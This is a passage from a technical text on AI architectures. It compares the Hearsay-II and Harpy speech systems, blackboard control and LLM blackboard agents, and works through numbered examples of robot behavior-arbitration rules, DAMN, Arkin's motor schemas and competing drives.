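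"Are Reddy" was still rated 91, so the program could not yet discard it. It deactivated several dozen hypotheses that were unlikely to lead to anything better than the complete sentence, then worked on the rest. "Are Reddy cited by" was rated 80, but the only word the grammar allowed next was "any", which matched the sound with a score of just 30. "Are Reddy or" and "are Reddy and" were rated no higher than 79. After 38 steps the program accepted the correct sentence, and a final module translated it into an instruction to narrow a list of papers to those by the two authors.

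The hypothesis "Reddy" lost because everything that could follow it fitted badly, while a phrase growing from the other end of the sentence kept fitting well. No module had to establish that "Reddy" was wrong. The program had two correct islands to start from, and this redundancy can make it more robust. Erman and colleagues mention cases in which errors by the modules blocked a full interpretation from one correct island but not from another, although they don't say how many. Pursuing the wrong hypothesis used up only computing time, whereas a robot that sets off toward the wrong door also uses up its battery.

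### Hearsay-II beside Harpy

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) set common goals for the several speech systems it funded between 1971 and 1976. Each system was to accept connected speech from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room, with a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a restricted grammar, and misunderstand fewer than 10 percent of sentences. Processing was to take no more than a few times the length of the speech on a computer that executed 100 million instructions a second, or about 300 million instructions per second of speech. A sentence with a misheard word could still count as understood if it led to the right database query.

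Carnegie-Mellon entered a second system, Harpy, with almost the opposite design. Bruce Lowerre developed it by studying two earlier programs, as he describes in *The Harpy speech recognition system* (1976). Hearsay-I, the forerunner of Hearsay-II, used separate modules. Dragon put all its knowledge into one network and searched every path through it, which made it more accurate than Hearsay-I but five to ten times slower. Lowerre kept the network but searched only the best paths through it.

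Before Harpy processed any speech, a compiler program built a network of 15,000 nodes from the grammar, the pronunciations of all the words, and rules for how neighboring words run together. Every path from start to finish was one way of pronouncing one permitted sentence. Compiling the network took 13 hours. To recognize a sentence, Harpy moved through the recording from left to right, one segment at a time, and scored each surviving path on how well it matched so far. It dropped any path whose score fell too far behind the best one, so it kept many paths when the scores were close and few when one path was clearly ahead. This method, beam search, usually required matching only about 3 percent of the nodes.

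Erman and colleagues reproduce the September 1976 results from a 1979 review by Wayne Lea. The branching factor is roughly the number of words the grammar allowed at each point, so a higher number means a harder task.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Sentences misunderstood | Million instructions per second of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA's target | – | many | – | under 10% | about 300 |
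| Harpy (Carnegie-Mellon) | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II (Carnegie-Mellon) | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM (Bolt Beranek and Newman) | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC (System Development Corporation) | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

Harpy met the target. Hearsay-II's error rate was under 10 percent with the easier grammar, but that test used one speaker and 22 sentences, of which it misunderstood two. A program with a true error rate of 20 percent would do that well about 15 percent of the time. Reddy, who helped to build both systems, reports in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that Hearsay-II misunderstood 16 percent of about 100 sentences with the same grammar. Those sentences came from the training data, on which a program normally does better than on new material. He also reports that Hearsay-II ran 2 to 20 times slower than Harpy.

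Carnegie-Mellon tried two designs on the same task, a kind of comparison that the early robot work lacked. On this task, Harpy was more accurate than Hearsay-II and needed a third of the computing. Harpy combined several kinds of knowledge without modules that take turns while the program runs.

It is harder to say how much of the difference came from the architecture. Erman and colleagues attribute some of it to a weak Hearsay-II module that judged how adjacent words run together. They saw no major reason why Hearsay-II could not have used Harpy's rules, and called the disparity an accident of the two systems' histories. Harpy also had far more debugging and tuning, partly because it needed less computation to run and partly because its structure settled earlier, while Hearsay-II's set of modules changed massively very late in the program.

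Their remaining explanation concerns the design. Harpy was efficient enough to keep considering a path through several badly matching segments. Hearsay-II had to commit earlier, so it was more likely to discard the correct interpretation. Choosing which module to run next took time that it could have used to examine more possibilities.

Harpy's paths still competed on their scores at every segment, but the system did not have to decide which module should work next. Hearsay-II contained something like Harpy on a small scale, because its word-rating procedure had a pronunciation network for each word. Erman and colleagues concluded that once people have found a satisfactory method for a problem, they should compile it and run it directly. A blackboard's flexibility is worth the overhead when nobody knows in advance which steps will work, or when the knowledge won't fit into a single network.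 Erman and colleagues expected Harpy to have trouble with languages that needed more complex kinds of knowledge, but the 1976 evaluation did not test that.

### Scheduling becomes a problem of its own

The designers wanted Hearsay-II to work on whatever looked most promising at the moment, a strategy they called opportunistic. Early versions worked this way at every level, which did harm at the lower ones. MOW found only about 75 percent of the words spoken, and on average a correct word ranked between fourth and fifth among the 20 or so wrong ones that overlapped it. With ratings this poor, the scheduler concentrated on the wrong places. The group therefore made the program finish all the segments, then all the syllables, then the words, and let the scheduler choose freely only from the level of word sequences upward.

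At those higher levels the order of work mattered a lot. In one experiment the group compared the scheduler with a version that repeatedly ran every action whose condition held. The version with the scheduler failed to recognize 29 percent of sentences word for word, against 48 percent for the other, and took less than half the processing time. In a second experiment, starting from islands anywhere in the sentence gave an error rate of 33 percent, against 53 percent for working from left to right.

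By contrast, SRI and Bolt Beranek and Newman found that starting from islands did worse than some forms of left-to-right search. Erman and colleagues think this was because those laboratories started from single words, while Hearsay-II started from sequences of several words, whose ratings were much more reliable. When they tried single words themselves, starting from islands did worse in Hearsay-II too. So the best scheduling strategy depended on how reliable the modules' ratings were, and could change when a module changed.

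Hearsay-II did not keep its strategies for ordering work in one place. The programmers gave a high priority to the modules that found islands, so that work on phrases would wait until there were enough good ones. They chose the priorities by watching training runs and did not change them during tests. Two other modules limited how many hypotheses the rest could create, and raised the limit if the search stalled. The program could therefore adjust how widely it searched, but most of its strategy was in settings that no module could inspect or replace.

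Barbara Hayes-Roth, a Stanford researcher, gave the name "control problem" to the question of which possible action a system should perform at each point. In *A Blackboard Architecture for Control* (1985), she proposed that a system solve this problem the same way it solves its main task. Her architecture, BB1, has one blackboard for partial solutions to the task and another for decisions about how to work, such as an overall strategy, the part of the problem to concentrate on now, and rules for preferring one kind of action to another. Some knowledge sources, the control modules, write and remove these decisions. The scheduler rates all waiting actions, including those of the control modules, against the current decisions.

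In a BB1 version of Hearsay-II, one control module could write "prefer actions that create islands" at the start. Once there were four good islands, another could replace that entry with "prefer actions that extend the longest phrase". If the phrase stopped improving, a third could change the strategy again. The scheduler would stay the same throughout. A forerunner of this approach was Hearsay-III, in which Balzer and colleagues used one blackboard for interpretation and another for scheduling.

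BB1 made strategies visible and easier to change, but people still had to supply good ones, and each control decision took computing time away from the task. Corkill, Gallagher and Johnson say the blackboard idea is relatively simple to describe but "deceptively difficult" to implement effectively for a particular application. *The Evolution of Blackboard Control Architectures*, a 30-page survey by Carver and Lesser published in 1994, covers the rival control schemes.

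### Did these systems have a central planner?

Hearsay-II had a central scheduler that ranked possible actions in a single queue and chose one at a time. The scheduler used a forecast of what each action would probably add to the blackboard, but it did not plan sequences of actions. Removing the ranking increased errors by almost two-thirds.

BB1, by contrast, combines planning at several levels of detail with opportunistic choice, according to Johnson and Hayes-Roth's *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture* (1987). The paper adds reasoning backward from goals and demonstrates it in a program called PROTEAN. A BB1 system can therefore follow a plan, with a strategy covering many steps. But the modules build the plan piece by piece and can abandon it partway through, and its steps are computations rather than movements in the world.

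Barbara and Frederick Hayes-Roth had also used a blackboard to model how people plan a set of errands. Some modules suggested routes, others detected places that were close together, and others set priorities. Together the modules produced a plan for acting in the world, so a planner can itself be built from competing modules.

Coherence was also easier for Hearsay-II than it is for an animal. All its modules served one goal, the most credible interpretation of the sentence, whereas an animal has competing needs such as hunger and thirst. RPOL put all the modules' results on one scale, and the grammar ruled out combinations that didn't fit together. The program had to commit itself only once, at the end, so it could switch between islands without the harm that dithering does to an animal. The evidence from speech therefore shows how modules can pool uncertain information, but it is of little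 help in deciding how they should share a body.

### Why Brooks rejected the comparison

In *Intelligence Without Representation*, Brooks considered whether his layered robots were blackboard systems. He granted that they could be described that way if each process were wired to the one spot on the blackboard that it read, but he thought the analogy was forced. In his robots, explicit and permanent connections determine where each module gets its information. Blackboard systems rely on making almost all information available to every module, and they tend to hide which module produced it.

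Shared memory let one search in Hearsay-II help another without anyone having arranged it. When the program needed a word in front of "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", "any" was already on the blackboard, because the program had put it there while extending "are". In Allen, an engineer would have had to foresee the need and run a wire. But most Hearsay-II modules still kept private data in special formats, and the group's attempts to move this internal work onto the blackboard either failed completely or slowed the program intolerably.

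Anonymity separates the two designs less clearly. The difference Brooks pointed to is real, but it lies in what the builders have to know. In Allen, the module Avoid had no information about whether a heading came from Wander or from Pathplan, but the engineer who had connected the wires knew. In Hearsay-II, even the programmers didn't need to know where data came from. Whoever wrote a grammar module could ignore which program had found the words, and the group later replaced both of the modules that proposed words.

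The scheduler is a sharper difference between the designs than either of these. Allen had none, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler ranked all the waiting work on every cycle, and the whole system would have stopped if it had. On this point the office robot, with its fixed list of priorities, is closer to Hearsay-II than to Allen. The scheduler also let Hearsay-II change its priorities with the state of the problem, which Allen could not do. Allen's fixed priorities were faster, and a robot about to hit a wall needs speed more than a program analyzing a recording does.

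### Language models on a blackboard

Researchers have recently returned to the design with large language models as the modules. Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, used it to answer questions that require finding data in a large, disorderly collection of files. A main agent posts a request on a shared blackboard. Other agents, each responsible for part of the collection or for general information retrieval, decide whether they can help, so the main agent doesn't need to know in advance what each one has. The paper compares this system with baselines including one that retrieves documents for a single model and one in which a central agent assigns work to the others.

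On three benchmarks, the blackboard version completed between 13 and 57 percent more tasks than the best baseline. It also scored up to 9 percent higher at finding the right files, on a measure that penalizes both missing and irrelevant files. These gains are relative, so going from 20 percent of tasks solved to about 31 would count as 57 percent. The design removes the central assignment of work, but the main agent still directs the work by deciding what to request.

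Han and Zhang (2025) stayed closer to Hearsay-II in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*. Their system uses the current contents of the blackboard to choose which agents act next, and repeats this until the agents reach a consensus. On tests of commonsense knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, it had the best average performance of the multi-agent systems they compared and used less text. But consensus among language models is a weaker check than Hearsay-II had, because agents that share a mistaken belief can agree on it, whereas a Hearsay-II hypothesis such as "are Reddy" had to keep matching a recording.

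## Rules for settling conflicts between behaviors

Hearsay-II could keep several readings of a sentence open until the end, but a robot must choose one direction at a time because it has only one set of wheels. Suppose the office robot meets a stack of boxes in the middle of the corridor. Its destination and charger are both straight ahead. A wide doorway on the left leads into a side room, and a narrower gap on the right leads past the boxes. Three modules score the three possible actions from 0 to 1.

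| | Left | Straight | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Goal | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Charger | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 1.1 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The Avoid module scores the doorway highest because it has the most room. The Goal and Charger modules score the direct line highest, although it runs into the boxes. A person pushing a cart would go right, which no module scores highest.

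### Five rules, one corridor

Let u(i, a) be the score module i gives to action a, and w(i) the weight the programmer gives to module i. Five common arbitration rules work as follows.

| Rule | Which action the arbiter picks | Result here |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority, Avoid first | highest u(Avoid, a) | left |
| Strongest wins | highest single score: max over i of u(i, a) | left |
| Weighted sum | highest Σ w(i) · u(i, a) | straight, if every weight is 1 |
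| Sum with veto | highest sum among actions with u(Avoid, a) ≥ 0.2 | right |
| Best for the worst-off | highest min over i of u(i, a) | right |

Fixed priority is the simplest rule. The arbiter needs only the first choice of the highest-ranked active module, so the modules don't need to rate actions on a common scale. Brooks's wiring works this way, and so does much of the logic in behavior trees, a later and now common way of writing robot control programs. But once the robot has turned into the side room, the boxes are no longer in front of it, so Avoid stops issuing commands and Goal steers the robot back to the corridor, where it meets the boxes again. Lecture slides from MIT (2005) describe subsumption as robust, modular and easy to tune one behavior at a time, but note that the robot may not take the best path and that priorities are hard to decide in larger systems.

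Under strongest-wins, control can pass from module to module as the situation changes. Once the boxes are behind the robot, all of Avoid's scores can fall, and Goal's 0.9 takes over. This works only if 0.9 means the same thing in every module. If another programmer had written Charger to use a scale from 0 to 2, its score for straight would be 1.8, and the robot would drive into the boxes.

The weighted sum selects straight because two modules score that action at 0.9 and only one scores it at 0.1. A collision therefore counts as a small loss that two conveniences can outweigh. Raising Avoid's weight to about 1.89 still leaves the robot going straight, and above that it goes left. It never goes right, for any positive weights on the three modules. To beat left, right needs Avoid's weight to be less than Goal's plus 0.8 times Charger's. To beat straight, it needs Avoid's weight to be more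 than Goal's plus all of Charger's, which contradicts the first condition. A weighted sum can miss an action that is acceptable to every module when the alternatives are each excellent for one of them.

A veto fixes this problem. If Avoid can remove any action it scores below 0.2, it removes straight, and right beats left by 1.5 to 1.1. Straight stays removed however many modules later vote for it. The programmer has to choose the threshold and decide what the robot does if Avoid removes every action. A jammed sensor that makes Avoid do so would leave the robot standing in an empty corridor.

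The worst-off rule also picks right, without a threshold. Its weakness is that it gives a trivial module as much power as a vital one. Suppose that we add a module for smooth driving, which scores left 0.3, straight 1.0 and right 0.05. The lowest scores become 0.0, 0.1 and 0.05, and the robot drives into the boxes for the sake of a smoother ride. (Mark Humphrys later tried a relative of this rule on competing learning programs.)

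### Second choices that a single command hides

The sum and worst-off rules require each module to report a score for every action, but in a subsumption architecture each module sends only its chosen action. Avoid would send "left", and Goal and Charger would each send "straight". None of these messages contains the 0.5 for right, so no arbitration rule could recover it from them.

Rosenblatt and Payton's *A fine-grained alternative to the subsumption architecture for mobile robot control* (1989) keeps Brooks's method of building a robot in layers, but criticizes the subsumption architecture mainly because other layers cannot access the information inside a behavior. Kaminka's university lecture slides, *Command and Behavior Fusion*, illustrate the problem with headings. An avoidance module accepts any heading from 20 to 160 degrees and ranks 90 highest, while a goal-seeking module accepts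 any heading from −30 to 30 and ranks 0 highest. If one overrides the other, the robot heads for 90 or 0, and the overridden module gets a heading outside its acceptable range. Any heading between 20 and 30 would suit both.

Kaminka also points out that a goal-seeking layer that overrides avoidance still has to avoid obstacles, so its programmer must duplicate the lower layer's reasoning in it. For example, Allen's Avoid module needed the same obstacle forces as the Runaway module it overrode.

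Rosenblatt and Payton's remedy was to break each behavior into many small units. A unit does nothing except turn the activations on its inputs into an activation on its output, so its role depends entirely on its connections. Instead of choosing a heading, a behavior raises or lowers the activation of every possible heading. Kaminka gives a small example:

| Heading | Avoid | Seek goal | Sum | Sum when an obstacle is close |
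|---|---|---|---|---|
| −20° | −20 | +25 | +5 | −27.5 |
| 20° | −10 | +5 | −5 | −17.5 |
| 30° | +30 | +10 | +40 | +65 |
| 160° | +60 | −30 | +30 | +105 |

The sum is highest at 30 degrees, the second choice of both modules. In the last column, a rule doubles the weight of Avoid and halves the weight of Seek goal whenever an obstacle is close, and the robot turns most of the way round. With the weights reversed, for open ground, it would head for −20 degrees. Such a rule makes the arbitration more flexible, but whoever writes it must still solve the original problem of deciding which need matters when.

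The units also let a new behavior read any intermediate result of an old one. A behavior that controls speed, for instance, can use the old layer's record of how far each path is clear instead of recomputing it. But once a new layer depends on a unit deep inside an old one, developers can no longer freely rewrite the old layer, and being able to change one module at a time was a large part of the case for modules.

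A network of this kind is a free-flow hierarchy, in which every branch stays active and the choice happens only at the bottom, among the actions themselves. In Tinbergen's hierarchy of instincts, by contrast, an animal that has settled on feeding no longer takes water into account when it chooses a direction. Tyrrell's extended version of Rosenblatt and Payton's design did best in the simulated world where he compared several mechanisms, though *hierarchy and sequence vs full parallelism in action selection* reports that an agent that ignores much of its surroundings while pursuing an urgent goal can also be very successful there.

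### DAMN, and a kilometer of open country

At Carnegie Mellon, Rosenblatt developed a voting system called the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation (DAMN). Each behavior votes for or against every action on a fixed list. An arbiter multiplies the votes by the behaviors' weights, adds them up, and sends the winning action to the vehicle. Rosenblatt (1997) stressed that this satisfies several goals at once without averaging commands. If one behavior votes to steer left of a tree and another votes to steer right of it, neither has voted to steer into the tree.

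*A Reactive System for Open Terrain Navigation* (Langer, Rosenblatt and Hebert, 1994) describes a navigation system on a converted military truck. The truck's laser scanner produced two images of the ground per second. A perception program divided the ground into cells 20 centimeters across and marked those too steep or uneven to cross. A second program kept a list of the marked cells up to 20 meters ahead and 10 meters to either side. It did not build a detailed map of the terrain, because an accurate one takes too long to compute and the truck could drive over fairly rough ground anyway.

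Two behaviors then voted on 39 steering arcs, from a sharp left to a sharp right. The obstacle behavior gave −1 to an arc that would hit a marked patch within a set minimum distance, and +1 to an arc with no collision before a set maximum distance. An arc with a collision between those distances got a negative vote that weakened with distance, and arcs that passed close to a patch lost some of their score. The other behavior voted for arcs leading toward the next waypoint.

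In the experiment, people supplied ten waypoints about 100 meters apart, and the truck had no other prior knowledge of the terrain, which included hills, rocks and ditches. It completed a one-kilometer loop at an average of two meters per second without anyone intervening, and processed an estimated 800 images. Langer and colleagues present this as a typical run, but they don't say how many runs there were or how the others ended. They also did not drive the same course with a different arbitration rule. The run therefore shows that summed votes can steer a heavy vehicle over rough terrain between human-chosen waypoints, but not how much the voting and the fast perception each contributed.

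A −1 vote in DAMN is not a formal veto, but the weights keep the sum from failing as it does in the corridor. DAMN scales the weights to add up to 1. If the obstacle behavior has weight w, an arc it rates −1 can total at most 1 − 2w, even if every other behavior votes +1. An arc it rates +1 totals at least 2w − 1, even if every other behavior votes −1. So when w is above one half, an arc it rates +1 always beats one it rates −1. DAMN robots reached their goals and avoided obstacles with w at 0.75 and at 0.9, which suggests that the exact weights don't matter much.

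The guarantee fails when no arc is clear. If w = 0.75, and the obstacle behavior gives its best remaining arc −0.4 while the other behaviors give it −1, that arc totals −0.55. A forbidden arc that the other behaviors give +1 totals −0.5, so the vehicle takes it. With w = 0.9, the totals would be −0.46 and −0.8, and the vehicle would take the better arc.

For speed, DAMN instead has each behavior propose the highest speed that meets its own constraint, and the arbiter takes the lowest proposal. Adding or averaging the proposals would be dangerous. Kaminka describes one behavior that calls for high speed because the goal is far away and another that calls for a stop because an obstacle is near. Blending them gives a moderate speed, and the robot may not slow down enough. He also warns that a compromise should cover all parts of a command, such as heading and speed, together. If the heading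 comes from one behavior and the speed from another, the robot can make a sharp turn that was safe at very low speed while moving at a speed that was safe in a straight line. Many of DAMN's speed behaviors therefore take the chosen turn as an input.

Rosenblatt's doctoral thesis, also from 1997 and also called *DAMN*, describes road following, cross-country driving, route following from maps and remote control by a person, all combined with obstacle avoidance, on several robots. DAMN relies on a central selector. Rosenblatt and Thorpe (1995), in *Combining Multiple Goals in a Behavior-Based Architecture*, credit this centralized arbitration of independent votes with producing "coherent, rational, goal-directed behavior". A planner can also vote. Some DAMN behaviors searched a map for the best route and voted for the arcs that led along it, but the obstacle behavior could outvote them.

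### Arkin's motor schemas

Ronald Arkin of the Georgia Institute of Technology combined modules by adding their outputs. Each module, which Arkin (1989) calls a motor schema in *Motor Schema — Based Mobile Robot Navigation*, computes a velocity vector for the robot's current position, and the robot moves at the sum of these vectors. Arkin took the idea partly from a model of how a frog gets round a fence to reach a worm, in which the worm attracts the frog and the fence repels it.

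The schema for avoiding a fixed obstacle uses four quantities: the obstacle's radius R, the distance S at which its influence ends, a strength G, and the robot's distance d from its center. The push points directly away from the obstacle. Its size is

- 0 if d is greater than S,
- G · (S − d) / (S − R) if d lies between R and S,
- infinite if d is less than R.

The robot creates a copy of the schema for each obstacle it detects and removes that copy once it has passed the obstacle. A copy stays inactive until the robot is sure enough that what it has detected, such as a dark patch on the ground, is an obstacle. In Arkin's simulation, the schema began to push the robot away at 50 percent certainty, over a range that grew as the certainty increased. The schemas have no layers or fixed priorities, an arrangement Arkin compares to soup.

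A motor schema outputs a single vector, so, like a subsumption module, it gives no information about its second choices. Adding the vectors preserves strength as well as direction, and a weak vector can still change the path slightly. But the sum may be an action that no module would have chosen or even rated acceptable.

Arkin tried five schemas on a robot called HARV, which used ultrasonic range sensors. With only obstacle avoidance running, it moved to the most open place it could find and stayed there, and people could herd it around the laboratory, much as they herded Allen. Adding a random-motion schema made it explore, and some onlookers compared it to a sheep. When a schema for moving ahead replaced the random one, HARV went down the middle of a hall because the walls on both sides pushed it away equally. It also found its way between obstacles outdoors.

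In tight spaces HARV swayed from side to side, because a full sensor reading took two to three seconds and by then the robot had moved. For example, suppose the walls of a hall together push the robot toward the middle at 1 meter per second for each meter it is off center, and it is 0.2 meters too far left. It moves right at 0.2 meters per second, so if it gets no new reading for two seconds, it ends up 0.2 meters too far right, and the next reading sends it back. With readings every three seconds, the error doubles each time. HARV reached its goals without crashing, but at only 0.3 to 0.4 feet per second (about 10 centimeters per second). Arkin expected faster processing to cure the problem, and noted that driving faster would make it worse.

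### When the forces cancel

The best-known failure of summed forces is that they can cancel and stop a robot before it reaches its goal. Suppose a robot starts at 0 on a line, with the center of a round pillar at 5 meters and the goal at 10. The goal pulls with a constant strength of 1. The pillar has a radius of 1 meter, a strength of 2 and an influence that ends 5 meters from its center, so in Arkin's formula it pushes back with (5 − d) / 2, where d is the robot's distance from the pillar's center. At 4 meters from the center, the push is 0.5 and the robot still advances. At 2 meters, the push would be 1.5 and would drive the robot backward. At 3 meters, the push is exactly 1, so the forces cancel and the robot stops 8 meters short of its goal, with open floor on both sides.

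A small random force is enough to end this standstill. If something nudges the robot 10 centimeters to one side, the pillar pushes it outward with a force of about 0.033 and the goal pulls it back with about 0.013, so the robot slides around the pillar. Arkin used a noise schema for this, which produces a weak push in a random direction and holds it long enough to shift the robot.

If a long wall replaces the pillar and pushes straight back with the same strength at the same distance, nothing pushes the robot outward after the same nudge, and the goal pulls it back to where it was. The robot is stuck in what engineers call a local minimum. A random force of 0.2, even if it always pointed along the wall, would carry the robot only about 1.6 meters before the goal's sideways pull balanced it. If the wall ends 4 meters away, the robot needs a push of about 0.44, nearly half the strength of the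 goal's pull. Noise that strong would spoil its driving everywhere else. Kaminka also objects that a random field gets the robot unstuck but makes it unstable.

Giving the robot a memory works better when walls trap it. Tucker Balch and Arkin added a field that repels the robot from places it has already visited, so a trap becomes less attractive the longer the robot stays in it. Kaminka calls this solution surprisingly simple, but the robot must keep a record of its positions, and that record becomes less accurate as its wheels slip. If the only way out of a dead end is the way in, the field also pushes the robot away from the exit.

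The remaining repair is to have a module detect lack of progress and change something in response. In Arkin's example, an obstacle completely blocks the sidewalk a robot is following. One schema keeps the robot on the path while another pushes it away from the obstacle, so it stops. The path schema receives a signal that the robot has stopped and weakens its pull. The robot then leaves the sidewalk, goes around the obstacle, and returns once the pull recovers. In a hallway, weakening the pull would send the robot into the wall, so the path schema keeps its strength, and the robot stops and calls a planner to find another route.

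Arkin set a deadline to handle dead ends and robots that circle without arriving. If the robot hasn't arrived in time, the system calls the planner again, which uses a map that another program has compiled during the journey. A deadline that is too long wastes time, and one that is too short sends the robot away too early. Arkin shows HARV hovering at the end of a corridor until somebody opened the door, then going through. Waiting made sense only if the door was going to open, which is close to Kirsh's point that one failure can need different remedies. Arkin thought replanning would rarely be needed, but his robot's longer trips still depended partly on the planner for their coherence, because it set the route before the schemas started and repaired it when they failed.

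### What can be proved

Summing forces makes it possible to prove, under strict conditions, that the robot reaches its goal. Each force in the pillar example points along the line to one object and varies only with distance, so it always points downhill on some imaginary landscape. Adding the forces adds the landscapes. If U is the height of the combined landscape and the robot's velocity is v = −∇U (straight downhill, faster where it's steeper), then U falls at the rate |v|² as long as the robot moves. The robot can't go in circles, because it would have to climb back up, and it can settle only where the forces cancel. If they cancel only at the goal, the robot gets there.

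With one pillar, the forces also cancel at a point 3 meters from its center, but only a robot that starts exactly on the line behind the pillar ends up there. A robot that starts anywhere else outside the pillar reaches the goal. The same proof holds for a long wall, but there it shows that many starting points lead to the trap. To guarantee that the robot reaches the goal, an engineer has to know the obstacles well enough to rule out such traps, and a robot that discovers obstacles as it goes doesn't have that knowledge.

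The proof also assumes that the robot senses continuously and correctly, can immediately move in any direction, and faces obstacles that stay put. HARV swayed because it violated the first assumption. Adding noise or a memory of past places frees a stuck robot in practice, but the proof then fails because the robot is no longer moving downhill on a fixed landscape.

Avoidance prevents collisions only if it pushes the robot away from an obstacle harder than the other behaviors together pull the robot toward it. In the example, the pillar pushes back with 2 at its surface and the goal pulls with 1, so the robot can't touch the pillar. If a charger behind the pillar also pulls with 1, and a third destination there pulls with 0.5, the total pull is 2.5 and the robot drives into the pillar, even though each of the three is safe when only the avoidance schema runs beside it. Arkin's infinite force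 doesn't prevent this, because it applies only inside the obstacle, after the robot has hit it. A programmer who adds a module that is safe on its own to a working robot may therefore have to recheck the strength of avoidance against the total pull.

Combining modules' commands by adding or averaging them can produce an unsafe command even when each one is safe. Averaging two safe commands reliably gives a safe one only if the commands between them are safe too. If the two steer around opposite sides of a pillar, their average can steer the robot into it. Adding two velocities from which the robot could stop in time can produce one from which it can't. Voting on a list of actions prevents the arbiter from selecting an action in between, but it can still select a bad action from the list, as the corridor example shows.

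A veto gives the clearest safety guarantee. If the vetoing module rules out every unsafe action and at least one action remains, the chosen action is safe, whatever the other modules do. But the guarantee covers only one step. A robot can take a series of permitted steps into a narrowing passage, moving too fast to turn or stop, and then have no safe action left. Fixed priority has the same gap, because the avoidance module may take control too late. To close the gap, an engineer must show that every permitted action leaves another permitted action at the next step, which depends more on the robot's brakes, steering and sensors than on the arbitration rule. Rosenblatt and Thorpe left a more rigorous definition of DAMN's behavior to further research. Langer and colleagues did work out a safety margin for their truck, which had a minimum turning radius of 7.5 meters. They estimated that, with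 two images a second and a further half-second delay, the truck could detect a 20-centimeter step in the ground in time to steer around it at the speeds they drove. They concluded that the sensor's rate and resolution set hard limits on driving any faster.

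## Whether competing drives can behave like one consistent agent

An arbitration rule settles one conflict at a time, and an agent can starve even if each of its choices looks sensible. To judge whether competing drives behave like one consistent agent, an observer has to check whether a long run of choices fits the pursuit of a single quantity, such as food eaten or the chance of surviving the winter.

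### One scale for hunger, thirst and fear

The animal behavior researchers David McFarland and Richard Sibly argued in 1975 that all of an animal's motives must be measured on one scale. An animal can't eat and drink at the same moment, so hunger and thirst must be comparable for it to do one rather than the other. The same holds for every other pair of motives whose actions exclude each other. Spurrett's *Philosophers should be interested in 'common currency' claims* describes similar claims across the behavioral sciences, but researchers disagree widely about what the scale measures. The candidates include pleasure and pain, biological fitness, reward, and several economic notions of utility, and some of them are incompatible.

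An observer can work out a common scale for competing drives from behavior. Suppose an animal standing midway between food and water eats whenever its hunger is more than twice its thirst, and otherwise drinks. Hunger of 10 then balances thirst of 5, so doubling every thirst value puts both drives on one scale.

This works only if the same internal state and surroundings always produce the same choice, or at least the same odds. The balances also have to agree with one another. If hunger of 10 balances thirst of 5, and thirst of 5 balances a certain degree of cold, then hunger of 10 has to balance that degree of cold too. But an engineer could wire a robot so that its feeding module suppresses drinking, drinking suppresses resting, and resting suppresses feeding. Every pair of modules has a clear winner, yet no set of numbers can rank all three. Having to choose between incompatible actions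 therefore doesn't imply a common scale unless the choices are consistent, which is the point in dispute. Evolution might produce that consistency by weeding out animals whose choices form such cycles, but that needs a separate argument.

The scale may also exist only in the observer's description. The office robot with its fixed list (avoid, then recharge, then deliver) never compares battery charge with distance to an obstacle, but an observer can still assign the three behaviors values of 3, 2 and 1 and predict every choice. *Decision-Making From the Animal Perspective* describes a similar gap in biology, where elaborate theories identify the strategies that should maximize lifetime fitness but don't explain how a nervous system carries them out.

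Even if an agent actually has an internal scale for comparing its drives and uses it at every moment, it does not necessarily maximize anything over its lifetime.

### Food four steps from water

Food and water are four steps apart. Hunger and thirst each grow by 1 a step, and a step spent eating or drinking reduces the matching deficit by 4. An agent that always serves the larger deficit will dither, like the animal in the earlier example that walked back and forth between food and water. Suppose the agent arrives at the food with hunger at 12 and thirst at 10.

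| Moment | Hunger | Thirst |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives at food | 12 | 10 |
| After one step of eating | 9 | 11 |
| Arrives at water | 13 | 15 |
| After one step of drinking | 14 | 12 |
| Back at food | 18 | 16 |

Every visit lasts one step, and each ten-step cycle adds 6 to both deficits until the agent dies. A larger initial gap between the deficits helps only briefly, because one longer visit closes it and then the one-step visits begin.

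If each visit lasts n steps, a cycle takes 8 + 2n steps. Each deficit grows by that amount and falls by 4n, a net change of 8 − 2n. One-step visits therefore give the increase of 6 shown in the table. Four-step visits leave both deficits unchanged, and five-step visits reduce each by 2 per cycle. An agent that stays at the food until its thirst exceeds its hunger by 10, and at the water until its hunger exceeds its thirst by 10, soon settles into five-step visits and survives while it works off its accumulated hunger and thirst.

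No single choice in the fatal run looks wrong. Suppose that the harm to the agent is the sum of the squares of its deficits, so that large deficits matter more than small ones. With hunger at 18 and thirst at 16, taking one unit off hunger lowers the sum by 35, and taking one unit off thirst lowers it by 31. Serving the larger deficit is therefore the fastest way to reduce the sum if walking takes no time. The agent dies because its rule ignores the time it spends walking whenever it switches from one need to the other.

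Marshall, Favreau-Peigné and colleagues (2015), in *Cross inhibition improves activity selection when switching incurs time costs*, studied the same conflict with the same sum of squares as the penalty. Always serving the strongest motivation is provably optimal if switching costs nothing, they note, but rapid alternation is not optimal if food and water are far apart. Their simulated animal has a deficit x and a motivation v for each need, and it performs the activity with the higher motivation. For hunger (1) and thirst (2), the model is

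rate of change of v₁ = c₁ · (rate of change of x₁) + c · (x₁ − v₁) − k · v₂

and the same with the numbers exchanged. The middle term pulls motivation toward the deficit. If c₁ is negative, eating raises the motivation to eat, since the deficit is falling, and this positive feedback favors staying. The last term is cross-inhibition, in which each motivation pushes the other down.

Marshall and colleagues tried many values of the constants, over a tenfold range of travel times and a tenfold range of interruption rates, and in every case the best animals had cross-inhibition, with k larger than c. When k is larger, the two motivations move apart until one is high and the other low, so the animal switches less often. The gain was modest. Settings in the favorable region came within 3 percent of the best penalty found, and the gap between the best and worst settings averaged just over 12 percent.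 Deficits in these simulations did not grow over time, so a dithering animal lost some efficiency but could not starve. Persistence matters far more in the four-step world, where an animal that makes short visits never catches up.

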